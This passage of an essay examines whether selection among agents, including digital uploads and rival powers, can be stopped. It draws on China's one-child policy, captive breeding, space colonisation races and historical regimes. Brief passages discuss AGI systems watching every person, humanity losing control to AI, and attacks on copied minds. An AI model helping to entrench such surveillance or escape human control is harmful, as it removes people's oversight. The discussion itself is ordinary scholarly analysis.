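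Officials monitored pregnancies and contraception, imposed fines that could exceed a year's income, and dismissed state employees who broke the rule. In a 1983 campaign, doctors sterilised about 20 million people, many of them under coercion.

Families still evaded the rule. The 2010 census found about 13 million people with no household registration, many of them children whose parents had exceeded their limit. Local officials also had reason to under-report births, because they had targets to meet. Many couples aborted female foetuses, which the state found harder to prevent than extra births, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal figure of about 106.

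Demographers disagree about how many births China's one-child policy prevented. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979, during an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families. The government credited its birth programme with preventing 400 million births. Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang rejected that figure in 2013, pointing out that birth rates also fell in 16 countries that had started at a similar level. But Daniel Goodkind used the same 16 countries in 2017 to estimate that China would have had about 520 million more people in 2015 without birth restrictions, and he attributed about 400 million of that difference to the one-child policy. A comparison with Vietnam, which had a two-child policy, put the total difference at 360 million.

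Settling the dispute requires knowing how many children Chinese couples would have wanted as the country grew richer, which can't be inferred from averages in other countries. Births rose briefly after 2016 and then fell sharply, so by then many couples evidently wanted no more children than the old rule had allowed. This is much weaker evidence of what couples wanted in the 1980s.

The policy did not equalise reproduction. Minorities' share of the population rose from 6.7% in the 1982 census to 8.9% in 2020. Much of the early rise came from people re-registering as minorities, which in many places gave them a looser birth limit and other advantages. An exemption can therefore change a population's composition both through births and by encouraging people to join the exempt group.

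Unequal compliance would have a similar effect if it lasted. Suppose 95% of couples have one child, 5% ignore the rule and have two, and children copy their parents in this. The ratio of rule-breakers to others doubles every generation, so they become a majority after five generations. China's policy lasted little more than one generation, too short to test this. Uploads that copied themselves weekly would go through five generations in five weeks.

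Uploads could make monitoring easier or harder. A secret copy involves no pregnancy and no child who will later need schooling, but it needs hardware and electricity. Inspectors might find a large hidden population by its power use but miss a few stored copies.

### Equal breeding in captivity

People who breed endangered animals have far more control over reproduction than any government has had. They have tried to equalise reproduction so that a captive population doesn't adapt to captivity before they return its descendants to the wild. For fish, *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* describes culling eggs or young until families are the same size, which also reduces random drift.

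Frankham, Manning and colleagues explain in *Does equalization of family sizes reduce genetic adaptation to captivity?* that equal family sizes should halve the rate of adaptation to captivity, because they remove selection between families. Selection within families remains, since brothers and sisters inherit different genes. Exact copies of an upload would have no such differences. In a later review, *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs*, Frankham (2008) reports that equal family sizes slow adaptation but, surprisingly, do not reduce the harm to populations that breeders return to the wild.

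Equal breeding is also hard to achieve. Chargé, Sorci and colleagues (2014), in *Does recognized genetic management in supportive breeding prevent genetic changes*, studied a programme in Morocco for the houbara bustard, an endangered bird. Staff kept the birds in individual cages and inseminated the females artificially, choosing the males by pedigree so that each founder's line would contribute equally. They favoured chicks from over-represented parents for release and kept the others to breed.

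Selection was nevertheless strong. A female who laid one standard deviation more eggs than average contributed about 72% more chicks to the breeding flock than the average female. A male with a sperm count one standard deviation above average contributed 51% more than the average male. Over generations, the birds' genetic values for egg and sperm production, courtship and body mass all rose. Selection on egg-laying weakened over the years as managers got more chicks from poor layers, but selection on the males did not.

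The programme balanced founders' lines rather than giving every bird the same number of chicks, so it wasn't a pure test of the rule. Its main difficulty was that some birds bred poorly, and *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations* says that equal breeding of founders is often difficult or impossible for such reasons. A computer can copy a reluctant or unproductive mind as easily as any other, so the difficulty with uploads is instead preventing extra copies.

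### Gaining ground without births

Even if a civilisation counted births perfectly, selection could still act through differences in survival. Rice counts an agent that is still alive among its own descendants, so unequal death rates are also differences in reproduction. Suppose nobody is born, and each century 1% of the keepers but only 0.5% of the defectors die. The keepers lose their majority after 437 centuries, by which time about 98% of the original population has died.

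The government could close this gap by restoring each lost agent from its own backup. Replacing a lost agent with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor would bring back drift, and selling its place to the highest bidder would bring back selection.

A bigger gap is that agents' wealth can still grow at different rates. In Gardner's version of the Price equation, agents can have different weights, for example by physical size, and fitness is the growth in an agent's share of the total weight. If the weights are computing power, an agent can be very fit without having any successors. Suppose the defectors increase their computing power by 10% a year while the keepers' stays the same. The keepers' share of computing power falls below half in the 24th year, just as their share of the population did in the original example, even though they are still 90 of the 100 agents.

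A digital mind can turn this power directly into influence by using it to think faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, with enough hardware, digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. A defector who runs a thousand times faster than the keepers can do as much thinking as a thousand of them without needing a permit to reproduce.

The keepers might still be safe in a democracy, because they would have 90% of the votes and could tax the defectors. Or the government could cap each agent's computing power, but then it would have to decide whether rented tools count, including the specialised modules in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. Fixing everyone's share of all resources would avoid this problem. It would also impose by law the constant shares that Christiano expected from secure property.

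Values can spread by conversion, which requires neither births nor wealth. Suppose each defector talks to one randomly chosen agent per generation and has a 10% chance of converting any keeper it meets. If no one converts back, the defectors are the majority by the 23rd generation. Equal reproduction does not prevent this, because converts leave one successor each, like everyone else.

Copying minds may even make them easier to persuade. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, refine an attack, and then use that attack on every other copy. To protect against this, they suggest guardian AIs that screen what people see and hear, and saved earlier versions of a mind that can veto changes to it. Banning all persuasion would be simpler, but it would also stop keepers from winning defectors back and prevent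 anyone from correcting a moral mistake.

### Would ageless agents end turnover?

If agents never died, a civilisation could do without successors. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill writes that death naturally limits entrenched values and power. Digital minds don't age, and he thinks advanced technology might stop humans from ageing too. Rulers would then have a selfish reason to entrench themselves, since they could enjoy their power for much longer.

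But ageing is only one cause of death. An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of dying each year, roughly the risk for a ten-year-old in a rich country, has an even chance of surviving about 6,900 years. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million years, its risk of dying must be about one in 100 million per year. Keeping backups in many places might reduce the risk from accidents to that level, but not the risk from an owner or government that wants to destroy the agent.

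In contrast to MacAskill, Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have long potential lifespans but very short actual ones, because newer editions that make better use of the same hardware would replace them. Minds that don't age would then turn over faster than humans ever have. To prevent this, someone would have to guarantee each mind its hardware, which is feasible only if copying is limited.

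Fast minds could also make upheavals more frequent. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and confiscations kept their usual frequency, but measured in the time digital minds experience, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. For example, if an upheaval came once per century of experience and most minds ran a thousand times faster than humans, there would be one about every five weeks, or about 800 in 80 years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires an extremely stable peace.

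A commenter on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asked whether immortals with conflicting values would still undergo natural selection as they fought. They would if their values affected who survived or gained resources. The commenter also expected some immortals to want to create new beings unlike themselves, which would bring back both births and variation.

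Finally, an immortal can change her mind. MacAskill expects that people will be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and that some will make a conviction unshakeable, perhaps under social pressure to prove their loyalty. Such an edit can last if it includes the wish to keep it. Someone who edits herself to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to obey him, is unlikely ever to reverse the edit. Values could last among immortals who did this, with no births to regulate, but a conviction adopted in a week of enthusiasm could last too.

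## Whether outside rivals would restart evolution

A levy, a copying quota or an archive of exact copies affects only the agents its operator can reach. A society that held its members to one successor each could still lose ground to a neighbour that let its members multiply. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton can control evolution. If a smaller power suppresses selection among its own members, selection still acts among the powers themselves.

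### Selection between powers

A power that subsidises leisure or consciousness gives up some growth, because neither would need a subsidy if it didn't slow growth. Suppose such a power has 90% of the world's population and collects the 8.2% levy, which holds keepers at 90% of its own population while that population grows by 1% per generation. A rival has the other 10% of the world's population, and its members put everything into growth and increase by 10% per generation. After 26 generations, keepers are still 90% of the first power's population, which has grown by about 30%, but the first power now has less than half of the world's population. If the people are uploads that copy themselves weekly, 26 generations take six months.

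Leaders who can do this calculation may not wait that long. As with value erosion, Bostrom expects them to abandon their eudaemonic policies as soon as they foresee losing. Japan, which Forethought mentions, fits this pattern. It almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Nobody had conquered Japan, so the prospect of conflict was apparently enough to make it rearm.

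The argument applies only to values that slow growth. If free and educated citizens make a country stronger, as Dafoe thinks they did in the industrial era, then competition between countries spreads freedom and education.

War might also produce a singleton, by a route Bostrom calls a detour. Powers with all kinds of values would fight over resources in shifting alliances. Human allies can change sides, but advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Rival alliances would then compete for uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the eventual winner, whose members could never turn on them. The winning alliance would be a singleton, but evolution among its members could still destroy it unless it controlled that evolution too.

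Bostrom would rather create the singleton directly, without a war, to avoid the cost of weapons, the deaths, and the risk that someone uses a weapon that kills everyone. A war could also change the values the singleton is meant to protect, because eudaemonic agents may have to suppress their inclinations while it lasts to stay useful to their allies.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is probably broad enough to include any coordination strong and lasting enough to control evolution, so Assadi's list differs less from Bostrom's view than it seems to. Of the three, only a defensive advantage would clearly let separate powers keep their values without a higher authority.

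One reason to expect a world government is the long trend toward larger and more complex groups. The most complex form of life was once the single cell, then the animal, then the animal society, and human groups grew from hunter-gatherer bands to cities, empires and superpowers. Assadi counters that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, since one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for a thousandth or less of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

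States might form such a government voluntarily, or one of them might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That would require a much bigger lead than Britain's, because a country with 15% that outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor would reach only about 76%. Even a much larger economy may not be enough to conquer a rival. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul.

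Assadi takes an example of coordination without a government from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, risked overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for starting spots. Each fisher then moved over one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. As an example of coordination among states, Assadi cites the successful campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

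Both examples show that rivals can restrain themselves without a ruler, but a treaty to control evolution would be harder to keep. A fisher in the wrong spot is easy to see, while cheating on the CFC agreement took longer to find. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery, so the delay did limited harm. But a power that secretly lifted its limits on copying would gain an advantage that compounded for as long as nobody noticed.

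Assadi argues that even rational powers fail to make deals because they may not know each other's strength and may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed resources 60 to 40. The stronger country can then use its larger share to demand more. To prevent this, the two could deposit money that either would lose by cheating, or jointly build robots that enforce the treaty.

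But each side would have to trust the robots. A 2015 programming contest asked for software for inspecting nuclear warheads that appeared sound but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Better technology could therefore help cheats as well as inspectors, and Assadi warns against being confident that it will favor either one.

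Assadi's historical example of defensive advantage is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time, the farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere had no ships that could reach the islands. The Andamanese did not have to farm or coordinate with anyone to keep their way of life. But their safety depended on outsiders' poor technology and weakened once ships improved. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* likewise notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways around them.

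### A lower bound on the risk

If competition is bound to decide the future when all three conditions fail, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that they all fail. Assadi writes this as

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\bar{G})\,P(\bar{C}\mid\bar{G})\,P(\bar{D}\mid\bar{G},\bar{C})$$

where $\bar{G}$ means no world government, $\bar{C}$ no strong coordination and $\bar{D}$ no strong defensive advantage. Assadi recommends no particular figures. If each factor is 60%, the bound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

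The second and third factors are conditional, and this matters because the same facts can affect several conditions.

| Belief | Calculation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each condition has a 40% chance if the earlier ones fail | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 21.6% |
| The distrust that prevents a world government also prevents treaties | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 32.4% |
| No one conquers the world because defence is strong | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 10.8% |
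| Each condition has an 80% chance if the earlier ones fail | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8% |

Assadi's main point is that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss an evolutionary future. To get the bound below 1%, a person must be about 78% sure of each condition, or 99% sure of one.

The true risk could be higher than the bound, because a world government might collapse or never try to control evolution. If competition still prevailed in a quarter of the cases where at least one condition held, the 21.6% would rise to 41.2%. The risk could also be lower, because humanity might go extinct or lose control to AI systems first. Assadi scales the result down for this. A combined 25% chance of those two outcomes would reduce the 21.6% to 16.2%.

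The bound also depends on the assumption that unchecked competition always ends badly for human choice, which is open to doubt. If the values many people care about turned out to be fit, unchecked competition could still lead to a future they would have chosen. The product would then overstate the risk and would not be a lower bound.

### How much a singleton would have to control

*AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote for Forethought, discusses what it would take to stop rivals from emerging. In the dominant institution it describes, loyal AGI systems do every essential job, so opponents couldn't bring it down by going on strike and would have to attack it.

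The most thorough precaution would be to assign one AGI to watch each person. By one estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or roughly $88,000 per person per year. If the price fell tenfold per decade, which is within the historical range given by the same source, it would be under $900 after 20 years. Watching AI systems could be harder because a loyal system might not understand what a more capable one was doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI better than its own.

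Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that much less would be enough. The institution would need to prevent others from building weapons that could rival or destroy it, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't yet govern. It might also have to suppress ideas, but only those that could corrupt its own machines. Its citizens could still change the system by voting. Finnveden and his co-authors are least sure about computer security, since a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

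Even this minimum requires inspectors who can find every hidden weapon and every secret launch, which brings back the risk of tyranny. The ban on leaving is especially strict because one group that escaped could build a rival civilisation out of reach. The ban would become unnecessary once the institution had settled all reachable space.

### Colonies beyond the reach of enforcement

A government on Earth could not rule distant colonies in the usual way. A report of a rebellion on the far side of the Milky Way would take tens of thousands of years to arrive, and the response would take at least as long.

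Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require all descendants to share that desire. Another would require more careful checks as technology improved, so that the chance of a defection approached zero.

The chance that a new colony defects would have to fall quickly, because the number of colonies would be growing. If one colony multiplies to $10^{20}$ by repeated doubling, and each new colony has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting when it is founded, about 100 trillion colonies would defect. If the chance instead halves with every doubling, the expected number of defections per doubling stays at one in a million, and the chance of any defection over all 67 doublings is about one in 15,000. But once technology stops improving, the chance may stop falling too. These figures also leave out colonies that defect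 later. How many do so depends on whether minds that learn can keep their values.

A singleton could postpone colonisation until its methods were good enough, as Bostrom suggests. A power with rivals is less free to wait, because its rivals might leave first.

Forethought sees no conflict between distance and lock-in as long as every expedition has stable values. Colonies that met again after millions of years might have developed different methods, but they could settle their differences by a procedure they had all kept unchanged since departure. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Sun could avoid most of the difficulty by staying within a few neighbouring star systems.

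### A race for unclaimed space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what happens if nobody enforces a common law. In his model, colonists differ in their values or can change them, each colony makes its own decisions, and whoever reaches a star first owns it. A colony grows for a time $s$ and then launches "seeds", small craft that found new colonies at a distance $x$. The average number of new colonies that it founds is

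$$G = \frac{R(s)-F}{C\,A(x)}$$

if there are still plenty of empty stars. Here $R(s)$ is the colony's resources, $F$ is the cost of a launch site, $C$ is the cost of each seed, and $A(x)$ is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose stars are 10 light-years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. A colony that grows for 10 years launches 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 survives, so it founds 10 new colonies. If colonies grow tenfold in five years, one could instead launch 100 seeds after five years and still found one new colony. Its descendants would spread at 0.4 times the speed of light instead of 0.33. By the time they had crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, they would be 50,000 years ahead of the slower colonists.

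At the frontier, colonists who leave $G$ above 1 lose to others who trade some of their surplus for speed. This continues until $G$ equals 1 and each colony on average founds just one more, because all of its growth goes into replacing seeds that die on the way. Colonists who use resources for anything else fall behind, so the settlers of new stars are always descendants of the fastest racers. Racers also settled the regions behind the frontier, so other values find no refuge there. Hanson expects few colonists to remain in those regions, with large resources unused and those few in a hurry to leave.

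The result depends heavily on the number of generations. With hops of 10 light-years, crossing the Milky Way takes 10,000 generations, and an advantage of 0.1% per generation compounds to a factor of about 22,000. *Space races* contrasts this with long-range colonisation, where each trip covers a great distance, so selection has few generations to act on. According to Forethought, the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and on to other galaxies. A civilisation that sent its craft directly from home could fill the reachable universe in very few generations.

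Hanson's model also assumes that the colonists leave without a common law. Hanson (2008) makes this explicit by writing that the mix of strategies and goals among colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If every ship carried Bostrom's law, the colonies would not vary in the way the model requires. But if even one uncommitted group left at about the same time, a race would begin. Carl Shulman's blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) considers such a race between "Eudaimonians", who turn star systems into happy societies, and "Locusts" like those in Carlsmith's talk. The Eudaimonians would be in the same position as the keepers who postpone their giving.

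### Whether defenders would have the advantage in space

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give systems away, but nobody would take them by force. The groups that were strongest when settlement began would stay strongest if the first to arrive kept what they found, while an auction by governments would give that lasting advantage to the richest groups.

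Beren Millidge's 2026 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* argues that defenders would have the advantage in wars between galaxies. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), he explains that invasion ships have to slow down when they arrive. Equipment at home can accelerate them, but they must carry their own braking fuel, which also has to be accelerated. For example, a ship travelling at half the speed of light, with a rocket exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, would need to set out with 243 tonnes for every tonne that arrived. This limit doesn't apply to missiles that crash into their targets, because they don't need to brake.

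Missiles and lasers could still do terrible damage, but a moving target is hard to hit from so far away. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Unlike a planet, a habitat could change course at random during those 5 million years and end up almost anywhere.

Millidge warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong on specific points, and no one can test weapons at these distances. Military writers reach a different conclusion about space near Earth. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that advances in weapons, moving and supplying spacecraft, and tracking objects all favour the attacker. The two views are compatible, since a satellite follows a predictable path and its enemies are only minutes or hours away. But a civilisation must get through the stage in which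 attackers have the advantage before it can benefit from the distances between galaxies.

Colonies of the same civilisation might also become enemies. In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely, even if there are no aliens. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture of a war of all against all largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

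If defenders do have the advantage, Bostrom's claim needs qualifying. A power that owned a well-defended galaxy could devote it to leisure forever, however fast its neighbours grew. Its share of the universe might still be small, because a defensive advantage protects only what someone already holds. That advantage would also make the race for unclaimed stars fiercer, since no one could take them from the winners. A singleton might be unable to retake a colony that abandoned the founding law, so it would have to rely almost entirely on choosing and checking the colonists before they left.

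### Aliens and the expansion of the universe

No singleton based on Earth could stop aliens from evolving elsewhere. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson writes that even a power that dominated our civilisation would, in roughly a billion years, face competition from "grabby" aliens, which keep expanding and taking over territory. He concludes that nobody can lock in values forever. Forethought agrees that aliens are what would most likely end an otherwise stable society, since they might already be stronger at first contact. But it cites a model in which the first sighting is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. Lock-in could therefore last for the millions of years that its definition requires.

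The expectation of aliens could have effects much sooner, because leaders who believed that rivals were coming would have a reason to claim as much territory as possible now, and to spend less on leisure and art until they had it. This would be Bostrom's anticipatory effect on a cosmic scale. Its strength would depend partly on how well settled territory could be defended. If that territory was safe, the singleton would have to hurry only until it met the aliens' frontier. Otherwise, it would have to match the military strength of rivals it had never seen.

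Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem of escaping competition arises again each time civilisations from different planets meet. Assadi leaves these meetings out of the bound. If each meeting independently carried the same 21.6% risk, competition would have about a 70% chance of taking over at least once in five meetings.

The expansion of the universe will eventually end encounters with outside rivals. According to Forethought, only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies will be reachable in about 150 billion years. An institution that dominated its whole cluster of galaxies at that point would never face an outsider again, but it would first have to keep its values and territory for more than ten times the present age of the universe.

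## States and constitutions built to last

Rulers have tried for over two thousand years to make their own arrangements permanent, but few of those arrangements have lasted even three centuries. We can learn from these attempts which methods of stopping change lasted longest and what usually ended them, though not what future technology will make possible.

### Qin China

In 221 BCE the king of Qin conquered the last of six rival kingdoms and named himself First Emperor. He decreed that his heirs would call themselves the Second Emperor, the Third, and so on for ten thousand generations. Appointed officials who followed a single code of law would govern in place of hereditary lords.

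Qin Shi Huang's government tried to remove variation in ideas. The main account comes from Sima Qian, a court historian who wrote about a century later. He says that in 213 BCE the chancellor, Li Si, complained that scholars used the past to criticise the present. Li Si persuaded the emperor to burn the old collections of songs and documents and the works of the philosophical schools. Anyone who went on using the past to attack the present would die along with his family. Manuals on medicine, divination and farming were exempt, and court scholars could keep their copies of the banned books.

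Sima Qian served the dynasty that replaced Qin, and many historians doubt some of his details, especially the story that the emperor had more than 460 scholars killed the following year. The policy had little time to work. The First Emperor died in 210 BCE. By Sima Qian's account, Li Si and a eunuch hid the death, forged an order for the eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. A revolt that began among conscripts in 209 spread across the empire, and the dynasty surrendered less than three years later, after ruling a united China for about 15 years.

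Yet much of the Qin system outlived its ruling family. Han dynasty statutes found in a tomb from about 186 BCE repeat a good deal of Qin law. The Han lifted the ban on books but kept the title of emperor and much of the administration.

### The Confucian examinations

Later rulers had more success by changing the rewards for learning. In 136 BCE Emperor Wu of Han reserved the official teaching posts at court for experts in five classics associated with Confucius. Twelve years later he founded an academy where 50 students could prepare for government careers. Confucians were slow to gain high office. The historian Liang Cai counts only six among 77 leading officials of Emperor Wu's reign, and for centuries most men entered office through recommendation. Regular written examinations began around 600 and became the main route to high office under the Song dynasty, from about 1000.

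A family that wanted a son in government had him memorise the classics from early childhood. The state seldom needed to burn rival books. People could usually read Buddhist and Daoist texts, but this did little for their careers. In Price equation terms, variation remained, and the state controlled the link between what people believed, or at least wrote, and how much influence they gained. Bostrom's subsidy for eudaemonic traits would work similarly, but the reward would be successors instead of office.

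China's system of examining future officials on the Confucian classics survived two foreign conquests. The Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279 and the Manchus took Beijing in 1644, but both eventually used the examinations to recruit officials. The classics kept their official standing, with interruptions, for about two thousand years.

What candidates had to say about the classics changed a great deal in that time. Under the Tang dynasty, candidates for the most prestigious degree had to write poetry. In the 1070s the reformer Wang Anshi abolished the poetry test and made his own commentaries the standard, and his opponents later reversed this. In the 1190s the court banned the teachings of the philosopher Zhu Xi as "false learning". In 1313 a Mongol emperor made Zhu Xi's commentaries the official reading of the classics, which they remained for nearly six hundred years. In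 1394 the founder of the Ming dynasty had 85 passages cut from the *Mencius*, one of the set books, because he disliked what it said about the duties of rulers. A later emperor restored them.

Accurate copying also preserved mistakes. Benjamin Elman, a historian of the examinations, describes how scholars of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries showed that some chapters of the *Documents* were forgeries. The chapters stayed in the curriculum, including one with a passage on which Zhu Xi's followers had built much of their moral theory.

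Examiners could judge only what a candidate wrote, so a man who wrote excellent essays on benevolence might still take bribes. The system selected for knowledge of the orthodoxy and skill in expressing it, which is weaker than selecting for belief.

The court itself abolished the examinations in 1905, after Japan had defeated China in 1895 and foreign armies had occupied Beijing in 1900. Zhang Zhidong, one of the officials who petitioned for abolition, had come third in the highest examination in 1863. The petitioners wanted schools that taught modern subjects, and they thought families would not send their sons to them while the examinations still led to office.

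### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, wanted to preserve a distribution of power. Their family had won a civil war in 1600 and did not want any lord to become strong enough to start another. They limited each lord to one castle and controlled marriages between great families. From 1635 the lords also had to spend every other year in the capital, at great expense, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. These measures mainly kept some lords from growing much more powerful than others.

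The shoguns also kept out variation from abroad. They banned Christianity nationwide in 1614, forbade Japanese people to travel overseas in 1635, and expelled the Portuguese in 1639. They allowed the Dutch to trade only from a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Households had to register with a Buddhist temple, which certified that they were not Christian.

Japan was less closed than people often suppose. The historian Ronald Toby has shown that the shoguns kept up diplomacy with Korea and the Ryukyu kingdom, and Chinese merchants continued to trade at Nagasaki. The shogunate relaxed its ban on foreign books in 1720, and in 1774 a group of physicians published a translation of a Dutch anatomy text. The phrase "closed country" dates from 1801, when a translator coined it for a European traveller's essay on Japan. Around the same time, officials began to describe exclusion as an ancestral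 law, though it had started as a series of responses to particular threats.

Historians have also corrected the claim that Japan almost gave up guns. David Howell has shown that the countryside had many guns, which farmers used mostly to drive off animals. The long peace gave armies little reason to improve their weapons, so Japan fell behind in military technology without renouncing it.

Exclusion lasted for about 215 years. The American fleet that arrived in 1853 demanded access to Japanese ports, and the shogunate gave in the next year because it could not win a war, which badly damaged its authority at home. In 1868 it was overthrown by an alliance led by Satsuma and Chōshū, two large domains that had been on the losing side in 1600. For over 250 years the shoguns had restricted these domains but never eliminated them, just as equal reproduction leaves the 10 defectors in place beside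 the 90 keepers. Some families near Nagasaki had also secretly remained Christian throughout.

The victors announced that they were restoring the emperor's ancient rule. They then abolished the domains and the samurai class and built a centralised state with a conscript army. The imperial house had continued without a break, but its role had changed almost completely.

### The Soviet Union

The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, wanted a whole society to follow one doctrine, Marxism-Leninism. They tried to limit variation by censoring publications, suppressing other parties and, from 1921, banning factions within their own. They also controlled selection by requiring party approval for appointments to every important job, such as factory director or newspaper editor.

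Stalin went further and killed many of the people who might have disagreed with him. His successor Nikita Khrushchev said in a 1956 speech that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee chosen in 1934.

Soviet doctrine still changed, because the leader decided what it meant. Lenin allowed private trade in 1921, and Stalin ended it within a decade. In 1961 the party declared that the dictatorship of the proletariat was over in the Soviet Union, although Lenin had treated belief in that dictatorship as the test of a true Marxist.

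The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak describes a different kind of change after Stalin's death. Nobody had the authority any more to say whether a new phrase was correct, so officials copied the wording of earlier speeches more and more closely. Citizens went to the meetings and voted for the resolutions, but many paid no attention to what the words literally meant, which a check for errors in the wording would not have detected.

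Three elderly Soviet leaders died within 28 months, and in 1985 the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that Gorbachev's generation still believed in socialism and wanted to revive it. Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, and in 1990 the legislature ended the party's constitutional monopoly on power. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, but the troops they sent into Moscow never stormed the parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, 74 years after the revolution. Gorbachev had risen through a party that promoted loyal members for decades, and he dismantled its system while trying to save what he thought it stood for.

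### How long constitutions last

People remember large and long-lived political orders and forget most of the rest. Suppose 1,000 rulers each try to make their order permanent, and each order has a 2% chance of collapsing in any given year. About six will survive 250 years, purely by luck. Someone who studied only those six might wrongly conclude that their founders knew how to make an order last.

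A better approach is to count every attempt of a certain kind. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) did this in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* for the written constitutions of all independent states from 1789 to 2006. They counted a constitution as ended when another replaced it or a government formally suspended it, but not when politicians changed it through its own amendment procedure. Of 792 constitutions, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research, which treats a constitution still in force as having lasted at least until the end of the study period. Leaving these constitutions out would make lifespans look too short.

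Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that national constitutions lasted a mean of 17 years. Half were likely to have ended by 18 years, and about 7% didn't last two. The mean was 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Sweden's lasted 165 years before the country replaced it in 1974. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, similarly reports that only half last more than 19 years.

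Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, calculated newer average constitutional lifespans of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada, 52 for Oceania, and 15 for Latin America and the Caribbean. He counted constitutions still in force at their present age, so these averages will rise as long as those constitutions survive. He also treated Britain's unwritten arrangements, which Elkins and colleagues left out, as one constitution that began in 1689. Without it, the 43-year average falls to about 40.

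Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions adopted since 1945 were more fragile than earlier ones, while Jones found that no country in his Western group had written a new constitution this century. Both findings could be right, because many of the constitutions written since 1945 belong to newly independent states outside that group. Amendment is much more common than replacement today. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* lists 74 amendments and only four new constitutions among the additions that bring its data up to 2025.

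Constitutions were most at risk at around ages 10 and 35, and they seemed to become more secure as they approached 50. Old constitutions may gain strength from public respect, but the average risk could also fall because fragile constitutions fail first. Suppose half of all constitutions have a 10% chance of failing each year and the other half a 1% chance, and that these chances never change. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 50 years almost all the fragile ones are gone, and the average risk among the survivors is 1.1%.

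### Lasting by changing

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend. They estimated each constitution's ease of amendment from its rules, such as the size of the majority required. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Countries that choose flexible rules may differ in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

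Term limits can tempt a president to get rid of a constitution. A president who wants another term can obey the limit, amend it or discard the whole constitution. In 1937, Getúlio Vargas of Brazil discarded the constitution of 1934, which would have prevented his re-election the following year. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina got the limits amended so that they could run again, and their constitutions survived.

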